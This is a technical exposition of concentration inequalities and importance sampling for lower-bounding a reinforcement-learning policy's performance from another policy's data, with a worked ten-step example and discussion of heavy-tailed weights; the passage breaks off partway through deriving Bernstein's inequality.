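# Concentration inequalities for heavy-tailed importance-weighted returns: lower-bounding a policy's performance from another policy's data

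## Judging a new policy from data gathered by an old one

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of what happened under another. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, or state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the record of the states, actions and rewards. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. Many applications discount later rewards so that they count for less. A policy's performance is its average return over all the trajectories it could produce. The behaviour policy is the one that gathered the data, and the evaluation policy is the one whose performance is to be estimated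 without running it.

Running the new policy would show how well it performs, but a bad policy can do damage in the meantime. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives the example of a disease that is sometimes terminal. Doctors already follow one treatment policy and past cases suggest another, but trying it on new patients could harm them if it is worse. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) adds the automatic dosing of anaesthetics and the choice of online advertisements, where a bad policy mostly loses money. An estimate alone is weak evidence for switching, because estimates of this kind vary widely from one data set to the next, so an interval is more useful. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, while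 a wide one means that the data do not support confident claims about the policy. The lower end matters most to someone deciding whether to switch, which explains the interest in one-sided statements such as "with 95% confidence, the policy is at least this good".

### The importance-sampling identity

The first step is to put returns on a common scale. If the total reward always lies between a known minimum and maximum, subtracting the minimum and dividing by the difference between the two gives a return between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 20 on a scale from −100 to 100 becomes 0.6. Reversing these steps converts a bound on the rescaled performance back to the original units.

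Now write h for a trajectory and G(h) for its return, p(h) for the probability that the evaluation policy produces h, and q(h) for the probability that the behaviour policy does. The performance to be estimated is the sum of p(h) G(h) over all possible trajectories. The data, however, come from q. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(h) leaves the total unchanged:

Σ p(h) G(h) = Σ q(h) × [p(h) / q(h)] × G(h)

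The right-hand side is an average over trajectories from the behaviour policy, so we can estimate it from the data. The quantity being averaged is the importance-weighted return, X, which is the return multiplied by the importance weight, p(h)/q(h). A trajectory's weight is above 1 if the evaluation policy is more likely to produce it than the behaviour policy is, and below 1 if the evaluation policy is less likely to.

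So the mean of X is exactly the evaluation policy's performance. This makes X an unbiased estimate, although any single value may be far off. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, one trajectory is enough for an unbiased estimate. Averaging over many trajectories reduces the noise without changing the mean.

The formula looks useless at first sight, because p(h) and q(h) depend on how the environment behaves, and nobody knows that. But the probability of a trajectory is a product. It starts with the probability of the first state and then picks up, at each step, the probability of the action, of the reward and of the next state. The environment responds to the action and not to the policy that chose it, so every factor except the action probabilities is the same in p(h) and q(h) and cancels. For a trajectory of L steps with states s and actions a, what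 remains is

weight = [p(a₁|s₁) / q(a₁|s₁)] × [p(a₂|s₂) / q(a₂|s₂)] × … × [p(a_L|s_L) / q(a_L|s_L)]

An analyst can therefore compute X without a model of the patients or the customers. But the analyst needs a record of the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and a product of many ratios can become very large. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) traces the technique to two papers from 1949, and its first use in off-policy reinforcement learning to Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

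### Actions that the old policy never took

Multiplying and dividing by q(h) only works where q(h) is above zero. The support condition therefore requires the behaviour policy to have a positive probability, however small, of taking any action that the evaluation policy might take in the same state.

When the condition fails, nothing visibly breaks. No division by zero ever occurs, because an action that the behaviour policy never takes never appears in the data. What happens is that some trajectories silently drop out of the sum:

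mean of X = performance − Σ p(h) G(h) over the trajectories with q(h) = 0

If returns are never negative, the missing part can't be negative either, so the mean of X is at most the true performance. Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix and conclude that any valid lower bound on the mean of X is also a valid lower bound on the performance. For example, suppose the evaluation policy makes the right move with probability 0.8 at each of ten steps, the return is the share of right moves, and the old policy always made the right move. Every recorded trajectory then has return 1 and weight 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The estimate is therefore 0.107, while the true performance is 0.8. An estimate this low is useless, but it does no harm to someone worried about deploying a bad policy.

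This protection fails when returns can be negative, because leaving out the missing trajectories makes the policy look better than it is if their returns are below zero. This is one reason to do the shifting and rescaling first, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) requires whenever rewards can be negative. The protection also fails for the self-normalised estimate, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. In Thomas's counterexample, two outcomes worth 0 and 1 are equally likely under the evaluation policy, so the true value is 0.5. If the behaviour policy only ever produces the outcome worth 1, the self-normalised estimate is 1 however much data is collected.

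### What a lower confidence bound promises

Fix a tolerated error rate δ, say 0.05. A lower confidence bound at level 1 − δ is a recipe that turns a data set D into a number Λ(D) such that

Pr(performance ≥ Λ(D)) ≥ 1 − δ

The performance in this formula is a fixed, unknown number, and only the data are random. If we repeatedly gathered a fresh set of trajectories and computed the lower bound from each set, the bound would exceed the true performance in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

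Thomas describes a researcher who computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 on a new policy's performance and has to report it to an executive. The researcher can say that 0.8 is a lower bound on the performance at the 95% confidence level, but not that the performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the data are in, 0.8 either is or is not below the true performance.

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produces a bound, not any single bound it reports. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a procedure ignores the data, rolls a twenty-sided die, and reports 1 if it lands on 20 and 0 otherwise. A lower bound of 0 is always correct, and the procedure reports it 95% of the time, so the procedure is a valid 95% lower bound. But when it reports 1, that bound is wrong unless the policy's expected return is exactly 1.

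Giving the probability that one particular interval contains the true value requires a prior distribution over the possible values, as Greenland and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Morey and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the mistake of reading the confidence level as this probability the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They attribute it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. The mistake is common, and the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misreadings of confidence intervals in every group that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

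In the die example, always reporting 0 would also be valid, so validity alone is easy to achieve. A bound is useful only if it is also tight, meaning that it usually lands not far below the truth. Most of the difficulty with importance-weighted returns is in getting both properties at once.

Some bounds give up a little validity to gain tightness. An exact bound has an error rate of at most δ at every sample size. An approximate bound has an error rate near δ if a further assumption roughly holds, typically that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, but it usually needs far fewer trajectories to give a useful bound. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction for learning algorithms, calling them Seldonian if they satisfy the user's constraints with a guaranteed probability and quasi-Seldonian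 if the guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption.

Even an exact bound is guaranteed only if the trajectories are independent and the environment stays the same between the gathering of the data and the use of the new policy. Thomas mentions a robot that has worn down since the data were gathered, and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug. In the second case the old records make the drug look better than it now is, and a concentration inequality cannot correct for that. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use this to defend approximate bounds, arguing that if the environment drifts anyway, a false assumption of normality may be the smaller of two errors. That may well be true in some applications, but it doesn't show that the error from assuming normality is small, which is in doubt when returns are heavy-tailed.

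### The safety test

Using a bound to decide whether to accept a new policy requires a baseline, which is the performance the new policy must reach. The natural choice is the behaviour policy's performance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses the following procedure.

1. Split the trajectories into a smaller part (a fifth of them) and a larger part.
2. Use the smaller part to search for one promising policy, the candidate.
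3. Use the larger part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. If the bound reaches the baseline, return the candidate. If it doesn't, return "No Solution Found".

A policy that is worse than the baseline can pass the test only if the bound lies above its true performance, and with an exact bound this happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't depend on how the candidate was found. A poor search only makes candidates fail the test more often.

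An algorithm of this type must be able to return no solution, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, because a user may ask for very high confidence while supplying very little data, or may set a requirement that no policy can meet. The page also explains that the algorithm promises high probability rather than certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain could never act. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing solution trained by another algorithm.

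δ limits bad approvals as a share of all tests, not as a share of all approvals. Thomas illustrates this with an algorithm that returns "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and otherwise returns some policy, with the baseline set higher than any policy can reach. The algorithm meets the definition of safety, but every policy it returns is bad. Similarly, an organisation that tests 1,000 bad policies at δ = 0.05 should expect to approve up to 50 of them, and every approval will be a mistake.

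The split matters because X is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the evaluation policy is chosen without looking at the test data. Suppose each return is 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever the actions, so that every policy has a true performance of 0.5. The behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random for ten steps, which makes 1,024 possible sequences. After 1,000 trajectories, an analyst looks for a sequence that occurred once and had return 1, and proposes the policy that always follows it. That one trajectory has weight 1,024 and all the others have weight 0. The estimated performance is 1,024/1,000, or about 1.02, which is above the maximum possible return of 1. On fresh data, estimates for the same policy would average 0.5.

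The same selection effect applies to bounds. If an analyst tests two bad policies on the same data and accepts whichever one passes, the probability of a mistake can be as high as 2δ, and it can be far higher in a search through thousands of policies. In preliminary experiments, Thomas chose and tested policies on the same data and found error rates well above the permitted level.

One can still test several candidates by making each test stricter. With ten candidates, running each test at δ/10 keeps the total error probability at or below δ, because the probability that at least one of ten errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) takes this approach to optimisation under uncertain constraints. Its method generates all the candidates without the validation data, then raises the passing threshold by a margin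 that covers all of them. The union bound does not correct for candidates chosen after looking at the test data.

### A ten-step example

A small example lets us compare the bounds by hand. A policy moves left or right at each of ten steps. The behaviour policy goes right with probability 0.5 and the evaluation policy with probability 0.8. The return is the share of right moves, so the behaviour policy's performance is 0.5 and the evaluation policy's is 0.8. The support condition holds because the behaviour policy takes both actions.

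Each right move multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each left move by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Their order does not matter, so a trajectory with k right moves has weight 1.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ. The table lists probabilities under the behaviour policy, and the last column is the probability times X.

| Right moves | Return | Weight | Weighted return X | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
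| 10 | 1.0 | 109.95 | 109.95 | 1/1024 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 27.49 | 24.74 | 10/1024 | 0.242 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.87 | 5.50 | 45/1024 | 0.242 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.72 | 1.20 | 120/1024 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.429 | 0.258 | 210/1024 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 252/1024 | 0.013 |
| 4 or fewer | at most 0.4 | at most 0.027 | at most 0.011 | 386/1024 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, as the identity requires, but hardly any trajectory has an X near 0.8. About 62% have at most five right moves and an X below 0.06, and only about 17% have an X above the true performance. The range b, the largest possible value of X, is 109.95.

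The later sections apply each bound at δ = 0.05 to a sample of 1,000 trajectories whose frequencies match these probabilities. The sample is idealised, because it contains 0.98 of a perfect trajectory and a real sample can only contain a whole number of them. But its mean is exactly 0.8, so any gap between a bound and 0.8 is due to the bound and not to sampling error. The natural baseline is the behaviour policy's performance, 0.5. The evaluation policy is much better than that, but it passes the safety test only if the bound is at least 0.5.

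## Why importance-weighted returns have a long upper tail

In the ten-step example, the mean of X is 0.8 but the median is only 0.05. The distribution is skewed because the weight is a product, and every extra step increases the skew.

### A product of many ratios

In any given state the behaviour policy takes action a with probability q(a|s), so the average of the one-step ratio p(a|s)/q(a|s) is

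Σ q(a|s) × [p(a|s) / q(a|s)] = Σ p(a|s) = 1

This holds whatever happened at the earlier steps, so the product also has mean 1 for a trajectory of any length. Thomas proves this for any two policies that meet the support condition.

The typical weight, by contrast, shrinks exponentially with the number of steps L. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and in the example each step adds either ln 1.6 = 0.470 or ln 0.4 = −0.916 with equal probability, which gives a mean of −0.223 and a standard deviation of 0.693. After L steps the log-weight has mean −0.223L and standard deviation 0.693√L, so a typical weight is about e^(−0.223L) = 0.8ᴸ. This is 0.107 after ten steps and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after a hundred. The typical weight shrinks for any two policies that keep differing, because the average logarithm of a step's ratio is below the logarithm of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality),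 which is ln 1 = 0.

Over long horizons, the log of the weight is a sum of many roughly independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal. The weight itself is therefore roughly log-normal, with a peak near zero and a long upper tail. This approximation describes the bulk of the weights well but shouldn't be used to calculate moments, which depend on the far tail. For ten steps, a log-normal distribution with the same log-mean and log-variance has a mean square of 172, while the weight's actual mean square is 21.6.

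If nearly all weights shrink while the mean stays at 1, a few weights must become enormous. Any set of trajectories contributes to the mean weight exactly its probability under the evaluation policy, so we can work out which trajectories have these weights. If the example ran for a hundred steps, the evaluation policy would make 80 or more right moves 56% of the time, so those trajectories would supply 56% of the mean weight. The behaviour policy would produce one of them about once in 1.8 billion attempts.

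### The second moment and the effective sample size

The second moment of the weight is the mean of its square. For a single step it is

Σ q(a|s) × [p(a|s) / q(a|s)]² = 1 + Σ [p(a|s) − q(a|s)]² / q(a|s)

which is above 1 unless the two policies agree. The squared difference is divided by q(a|s), so the costliest disagreements are over actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. In the example the second moment is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36 per step. The steps are independent, so their second moments multiply, giving 1.36¹⁰ = 21.6 over ten steps and about 2 × 10¹³ over a hundred. In a real problem the factor varies from state to state, but the growth is still exponential as long as the factor stays above some fixed number greater than 1.

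Multiplying the importance weight by the return changes little. In the example, X has a second moment of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 4.3, more than five times its mean. The perfect trajectory accounts for 61% of the second moment.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, describe the growth with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of order α is

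D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ q(h) [p(h) / q(h)]^α

At order 2, the Rényi divergence D₂ is the logarithm of the weight's second moment, so the second moment is d₂ = exp(D₂) and the variance is d₂ − 1. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-weight of trajectories drawn from the evaluation policy. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest possible weight. All three divergences add across independent steps. In the example, they are 0.193 (order 1), 0.307 (order 2) and 0.470 (infinite order) per step.

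The effective sample size is n/d₂, where n is the number of trajectories. It is meant to measure how many trajectories from the evaluation policy would be as informative as the n weighted ones. The original definition concerns the self-normalised estimate, but Metelli and colleagues also prove that for returns between 0 and 1, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at most one divided by the effective sample size. With 1,000 trajectories, the effective sample size is 1,000/21.6, or about 46, in the ten-step example and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at a hundred steps.

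Even 46 is an overestimate here. The average of 1,000 values of X has a standard deviation of 0.137, while the return of a single run of the evaluation policy has a standard deviation of 0.126. One run of the evaluation policy would therefore give a slightly more precise estimate than 1,000 weighted trajectories from the old policy.

### Weights with a ceiling

With finitely many actions and steps, the weight can't exceed the largest one-step ratio raised to the power L. X is then bounded, so all its moments are finite and it has no heavy tail in the strict sense. But the bound is often so far above any value in the data that it is of little help.

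Thomas and colleagues plot the weighted returns from 100,000 trajectories of a simplified mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill within 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return is about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, but the largest they observed was about 316, and the mean was 0.191. In Thomas's gridworld, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid for up to 100 steps. The behaviour policy picks each of the four directions with probability 0.25, and the evaluation policy is nearly deterministic in some squares, so the importance ratio can reach almost 4 at each step and the largest possible weighted return is 8.9 × 10⁵⁹. Among 500,000 weighted returns, about 70% were close to zero and the largest was 68.3. Their average was 0.900, which matches the true performance to three decimal places.

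A tighter upper bound would help, but Thomas doubts that much improvement is possible in general. A good policy in this gridworld could walk to a particular square and then choose "down" until the episode ended. A policy that moves at random could produce the same trajectory, and the repeated "down" moves alone would give that trajectory a weight of about 4⁹⁶.

Below the ceiling, bounded weights can look just like heavy-tailed ones. A standard model of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−1/k). Here k is the tail index, and moments exist only up to order 1/k, so the variance is finite only if k is below 1/2. At k = 1/2, quadrupling x makes exceeding it 16 times rarer. In the ten-step example, successive weights differ by a factor of 4. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of moves, 176 have a weight of at least 1.72, 56 have at least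 6.87, 11 have at least 27.5, and one has 109.95. The frequencies fall by factors of 3.1, 5.1 and 11, which correspond to k falling from about 1.2 to 0.6. All three factors are less than 16, so over the whole range that 1,000 trajectories can reveal, the weights thin out as slowly as those of a distribution with infinite variance.

### Weights without a ceiling

With continuous actions, such as a drug dose or a steering angle, the variance can really be infinite. Suppose that both policies draw a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution with mean zero, with standard deviation σ_b for the behaviour policy and σ_e for the evaluation policy. The second moment of the one-step weight is the integral of p(a)²/q(a). Squaring p doubles its exponent, and dividing by q subtracts the exponent of q, so the integrand is a constant times

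exp( −a² × [1/σ_e² − 1/(2σ_b²)] )

This has a finite integral only if the bracket is positive, which means that σ_e² < 2σ_b², or σ_e < √2 σ_b. In that case the second moment is

d₂ = σ_b² / ( σ_e × √(2σ_b² − σ_e²) )

With σ_b = 1, the weight's second moment is 1.11 at σ_e = 1.2, 1.38 at 1.3 and 3.57 at 1.4, and it is infinite from about 1.414 onwards. An evaluation policy whose standard deviation is only 42% larger than the behaviour policy's therefore gives weights with infinite variance after a single step, and later steps can't make that variance finite. X also has infinite variance unless the returns from extreme actions are close enough to zero to offset the growth of the weight.

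When the evaluation policy is the wider of the two, the moment of order α exists only if α < σ_e²/(σ_e² − σ_b²) (Metelli and colleagues, appendix). When it is the narrower, the weight is bounded above again. When both standard deviations are σ and the means differ by m, the weight is exactly log-normal and every moment is finite, with d₂ = exp(m²/σ²). The second moment can still be large over many steps. For example, a shift of one standard deviation at each of ten steps gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

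The average still converges to the right answer when the variance is infinite, but it does so erratically. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) simulated an exponential target with three times the mean of the distribution they sampled from, which gives k = 2/3. They ran 100 simulations and still saw large jumps in the running estimates after 100,000 draws.

### How many trajectories are enough

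The variance can overstate the sample size needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that in many large problems the number needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Trajectories typical of the evaluation policy have log-weights near D, so each is about exp(D) times more likely under the evaluation policy than under the behaviour policy. Together they make up most of the evaluation policy's probability, so their total probability under the behaviour policy is about exp(−D). It therefore takes about exp(D) trajectories from the behaviour policy to see one of them, and a much smaller sample contains almost nothing that resembles what the evaluation policy does.

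The theorem makes this precise in both directions. Let w be the weight of a trajectory drawn from the evaluation policy. If n = exp(D + t) and returns lie between 0 and 1, the mean absolute error of the estimate is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(ln w > D + t/2)

If instead n = exp(D − t), consider the simplest possible case, in which every return is 1 and the estimate is just the average weight. The probability that this average reaches 1 − ε is at most

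e^(−t/2) + Pr(ln w ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − ε)

Both expressions are small once t is large compared with the spread of ln w. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best possible error bounds, so their theorem is more useful for estimating the order of magnitude of the required sample size than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular estimate.

One of their illustrations compares two binomial distributions, which give the same weights as the example here when the success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. The table extends the example to more steps.

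| Steps | Typical weight | exp(D) | Second moment d₂ | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.9 | 21.6 | 110 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 47 | 469 | 12,089 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,000 | 4.8 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |

At a hundred steps, exp(D) is about 100,000 times smaller than the second moment. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), the gap arises because the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the effect of the rare, very large ones, while the second moment squares the weights. The gap has no upper limit, since for the two normal distributions above, D is finite even when the variance is infinite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean absolute error may also be moderate when the mean squared error is infinite.

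It is easy to read too much into the smaller figure, though. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close a gap that Chatterjee and Diaconis left around the threshold. They prove that, over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges relative to the true value if and only if w/n tends to zero in probability. So n has to outgrow the weights of nearly all the evaluation policy's trajectories, not just the typical ones.

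At a hundred steps, a sample of exp(D) = 2.3 × 10⁸ trajectories has an 88% chance of containing none with 80 or more right moves, though such trajectories supply 56% of the mean weight. To exceed the weights of 97% of the evaluation policy's trajectories, n must be about 4 × 10¹², which is not far below the second moment. The required n falls clearly below the second moment only at longer horizons, because the gap between D and D₂ grows in proportion to L while the spread of ln w grows like √L, but both quantities still grow exponentially with L.

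### The tail that the sample does not contain

In practice, the exact second moment of X is unknown, and estimating it from the data is unreliable because a sample that misses the largest values doesn't show that they exist.

The perfect trajectory in the ten-step example has probability 1/1,024, so the chance that 1,000 trajectories include none is (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 38%. In those data sets, the estimate is worse than usual but looks more precise. It averages 0.69 instead of 0.8, while the sample standard deviation is typically around 2.6 instead of 4.3, and the effective sample size, if computed from the observed weights as (Σw)²/Σw², is near 81 instead of 46.

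An estimate that is too low is still a valid lower bound. The danger comes from data sets with too many rare trajectories, which make the estimate too high. About 8% of data sets contain three or more perfect trajectories, each of which adds 0.11 to the estimate. In those data sets, the estimate averages more than 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance can't work as a general test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance falls below it with high probability, and this sample size is the same for every pair of distributions, however different they are. The sample size in their proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't show that the test fails at practical sample sizes. But they also give an example where it does. With a hundred trials and success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the estimated standard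 deviation stayed fairly small from one draw to a million, including at sample sizes where the actual error was large.

Thomas's gridworld contains an extreme case. The behaviour policy is mediocre, with a performance of 0.90, and the evaluation policy is nearly optimal, with 0.97. About half the time, the evaluation policy goes down three times, then right, then down until time runs out. In the decisive square it chooses "down" with probability 0.993, compared with 0.340 for the behaviour policy, and this difference compounds over almost a hundred steps. The behaviour policy's probability of producing the whole trajectory is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. This trajectory accounts for about half of the mean of X, but no realistic data set will contain it.

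Thomas plots the estimate as trajectories accumulate, up to four million. It stays near zero until a trajectory arrives that is rare under the behaviour policy but fairly likely under the evaluation policy. The estimate then jumps and slowly decays as ordinary trajectories dilute it, until another rare one arrives. It remains far below 0.97 throughout. The self-normalised estimate looks much better but is hardly more informative. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, so it starts near the behaviour policy's performance of 0.90, and after four million trajectories it has moved little towards 0.97. An estimate that weights each reward by its own shorter product of ratios has much the same problem.

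In the same gridworld, data from the near-optimal policy gave accurate estimates for a slightly more deterministic version of it, because both favour the same actions. Data from a mediocre policy gave poor estimates for the random policy, even though the mediocre policy performed better. Accuracy depends on whether the behaviour policy often produces the trajectories that the evaluation policy favours. Neither the quality of the policies nor the length of the task determines this alone.

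### Diagnosing the tail

Several diagnostics use the weights themselves to detect trouble. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest the largest weight as a share of the sum of all weights, averaged over repeated samples, with a threshold such as 0.01. In the ten-step example, the largest share is about 0.11 if a sample of 1,000 trajectories includes a perfect one and about 0.03 if it doesn't, so the test correctly gives a warning in both cases. But Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a counterexample in which all but one of N equally likely outcomes have weight 1/2 and the last has weight (N + 1)/2. The largest share then looks tiny until the sample size approaches N. Someone with a fixed set of old records also can't draw fresh samples to average over.

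Vehtari and colleagues estimate the tail index k by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. This family approximates the upper tail of most standard distributions. From n weights, they use the largest 3√n or the largest fifth, whichever is fewer. For 1,000 trajectories, that is about the top 95.

| Fitted k | Meaning for the estimate |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | Very stable; the average approaches a normal distribution quickly |
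| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but the error of the plain average rises sharply near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance; usable in practice if the largest weights are smoothed |
| above 0.7 | Convergence too slow to be practical, and error estimates unreliable |

"Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" treats the tail-shape parameter k as a continuous scale, since an estimate does not suddenly become useless when k passes 1/2. It also recommends fitting k to the product of the weight and the quantity of interest, and here that product is X.

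A fitted k describes only the part of the tail that the sample reached. In the ten-step example, the weights are bounded, so all moments exist, yet a fit to 1,000 trajectories would give a high k because of the slow thinning described above. A high k is still a good reason to distrust an estimate, and in this example the average does behave badly at that sample size. A misleadingly low k is a more serious error. The fit extrapolates from the observed weights, which may show no sign of a trajectory with probability 10⁻⁴⁷, so a low k is only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable.

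In *Ordered Policy Optimization*, Cho and Xu (2026) measured tail indices while training policies with proximal policy optimisation. This widely used method improves a policy in small updates, using data from the version before the update. It discourages large changes by clipping the one-step ratio in its objective, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. In six simulated robot tasks, the fitted k was 0.47 for HalfCheetah, 0.51 for Walker2d, 0.52 for Hopper, 0.67 for Humanoid, 0.96 for Ant and 1.00 for HumanoidStandup. Only HalfCheetah's was below 1/2. Clipping does not prevent values above 1/2, because it limits how much an extreme ratio counts in the objective but does not change the ratio itself.

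The two highest values are the least certain, since the Pareto distribution fitted worst in those two tasks. A ratio whose mean is 1 cannot have a true k above 1. But the general finding is a bad sign for weighted returns, because these ratios are for single steps between successive versions of one policy, whereas off-policy evaluation multiplies many such ratios together, often for policies that differ more.

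Cho and Xu also show that the variance can be finite even when many ratios are large. In a control problem with normally distributed actions, they choose a new policy with k = 0.49, which gives finite variance although most of the ratios fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. For normal policies with equal means, k is 1 − σ_b²/σ_e², so k < 1/2 is equivalent to σ_e < √2 σ_b. Their training method pushes the largest ratios towards a tail with k = 0.33, and this target generally gave better policies than 0.49 or 0.70. Controlling the tail this way is possible only when one can still choose the evaluation policy, because a fixed policy and data set determine the tail.

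## Bounds from the range and the variance: Hoeffding, Cantelli and empirical Bernstein

When the tail is fixed, the lower bound has to allow for it. The simplest bounds take the average of the weighted returns, written X̄, and subtract a penalty ε. Such a bound is wrong only if X̄ exceeds the true performance μ by more than the penalty, so we need an ε that satisfies

Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ δ

The starting point is Markov's inequality. A nonnegative random variable with mean m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t, because otherwise values of t or more would alone push the mean above m. Applying this to X̄ with t = μ/δ gives δX̄ as a lower bound on μ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the ten-step example, the bound is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and more data does not improve it.

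### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality is proved by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the average's deviation from its mean. Because the exponential grows so fast, the resulting bound on the probability of a large deviation is very small. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the proof in four steps.

1. Fix a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. The event X̄ − μ ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) ≥ exp(λnε), so by Markov's inequality its probability is at most exp(−λnε) times the mean of exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − μ)).
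2. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the trajectories are independent, so this mean is the n-th power of the mean of exp(λ(X − μ)) for a single trajectory.
3. If X lies between 0 and b, the single-trajectory mean is at most exp(λ²b²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma.
4. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²b²/8 − λnε). The best choice is λ = 4ε/b², which gives exp(−2nε²/b²).

Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound

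μ ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The bound becomes loose in the third step. Between 0 and b, an exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its two ends. Therefore, among all variables in this range with a given mean, the one with the largest exponential moment takes only the values 0 and b. Such a variable has variance at most b²/4, with equality when both values are equally likely, and Hoeffding's lemma uses this maximum.

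In the ten-step example, b²/4 is about 3,022, while the variance of X is 18.7. The penalty is 109.95 × √(2.996/2,000) = 4.26, so the lower bound is −3.46, which is uninformative because performance cannot be negative. If the average stayed at 0.8, it would take about 28,000 trajectories for the bound to rise above zero and about 201,000 for it to reach the baseline of 0.5.

The large range comes entirely from the weights. Unweighted returns from 1,000 runs of the evaluation policy would have b = 1 and a penalty of 0.04, which gives a lower bound of 0.76. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to unweighted returns and notes that the bound can be conservative even then.

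### Using the position of the mean

A variable that is equally often 0 and 110 has a mean of 55, but the mean of a weighted return is at most 1. We can use this by keeping the two-valued variable in the third step and not replacing its variance with b²/4. The result is the kl inequality. Write p for X̄/b. The lower bound is then b times the smallest q that satisfies

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

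The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. There is no formula for q, but a computer can find it by bisection. In the example, p is 0.0073 and q is 0.0025, so the lower bound is 0.28. Like Hoeffding's bound, this one uses only the average, the range and the number of trajectories.

The textbook proves that this bound is never looser than Hoeffding's and shows that it is much tighter when p is close to zero. The bound's penalty is at most √(2bX̄ ln(1/δ)/n), so the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to b rather than b². Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, remark that Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains a stronger and more general result than the formula now named after him. Off-policy evaluation papers mostly compare against the weaker formula, which makes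 range-based bounds look worse than they are.

### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance σ² in place of b²/4. The proof differs from Hoeffding's only in the third step. Write Z for X − μ and expand exp(λZ) as 1 + λZ + λ²Z²/2 + … . For positive Z, each term after the squared one is at most λb/3 times the term before it. As long as λ is below 3/b, the terms therefore shrink, and a multiple of the variance covers all of them:

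mean of exp(λZ) ≤ exp( λ²σ² / (2(1 − λb/3)) )

The remaining steps lead to

μ ≥ X̄ − √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) − b ln(1/δ) / (3n)

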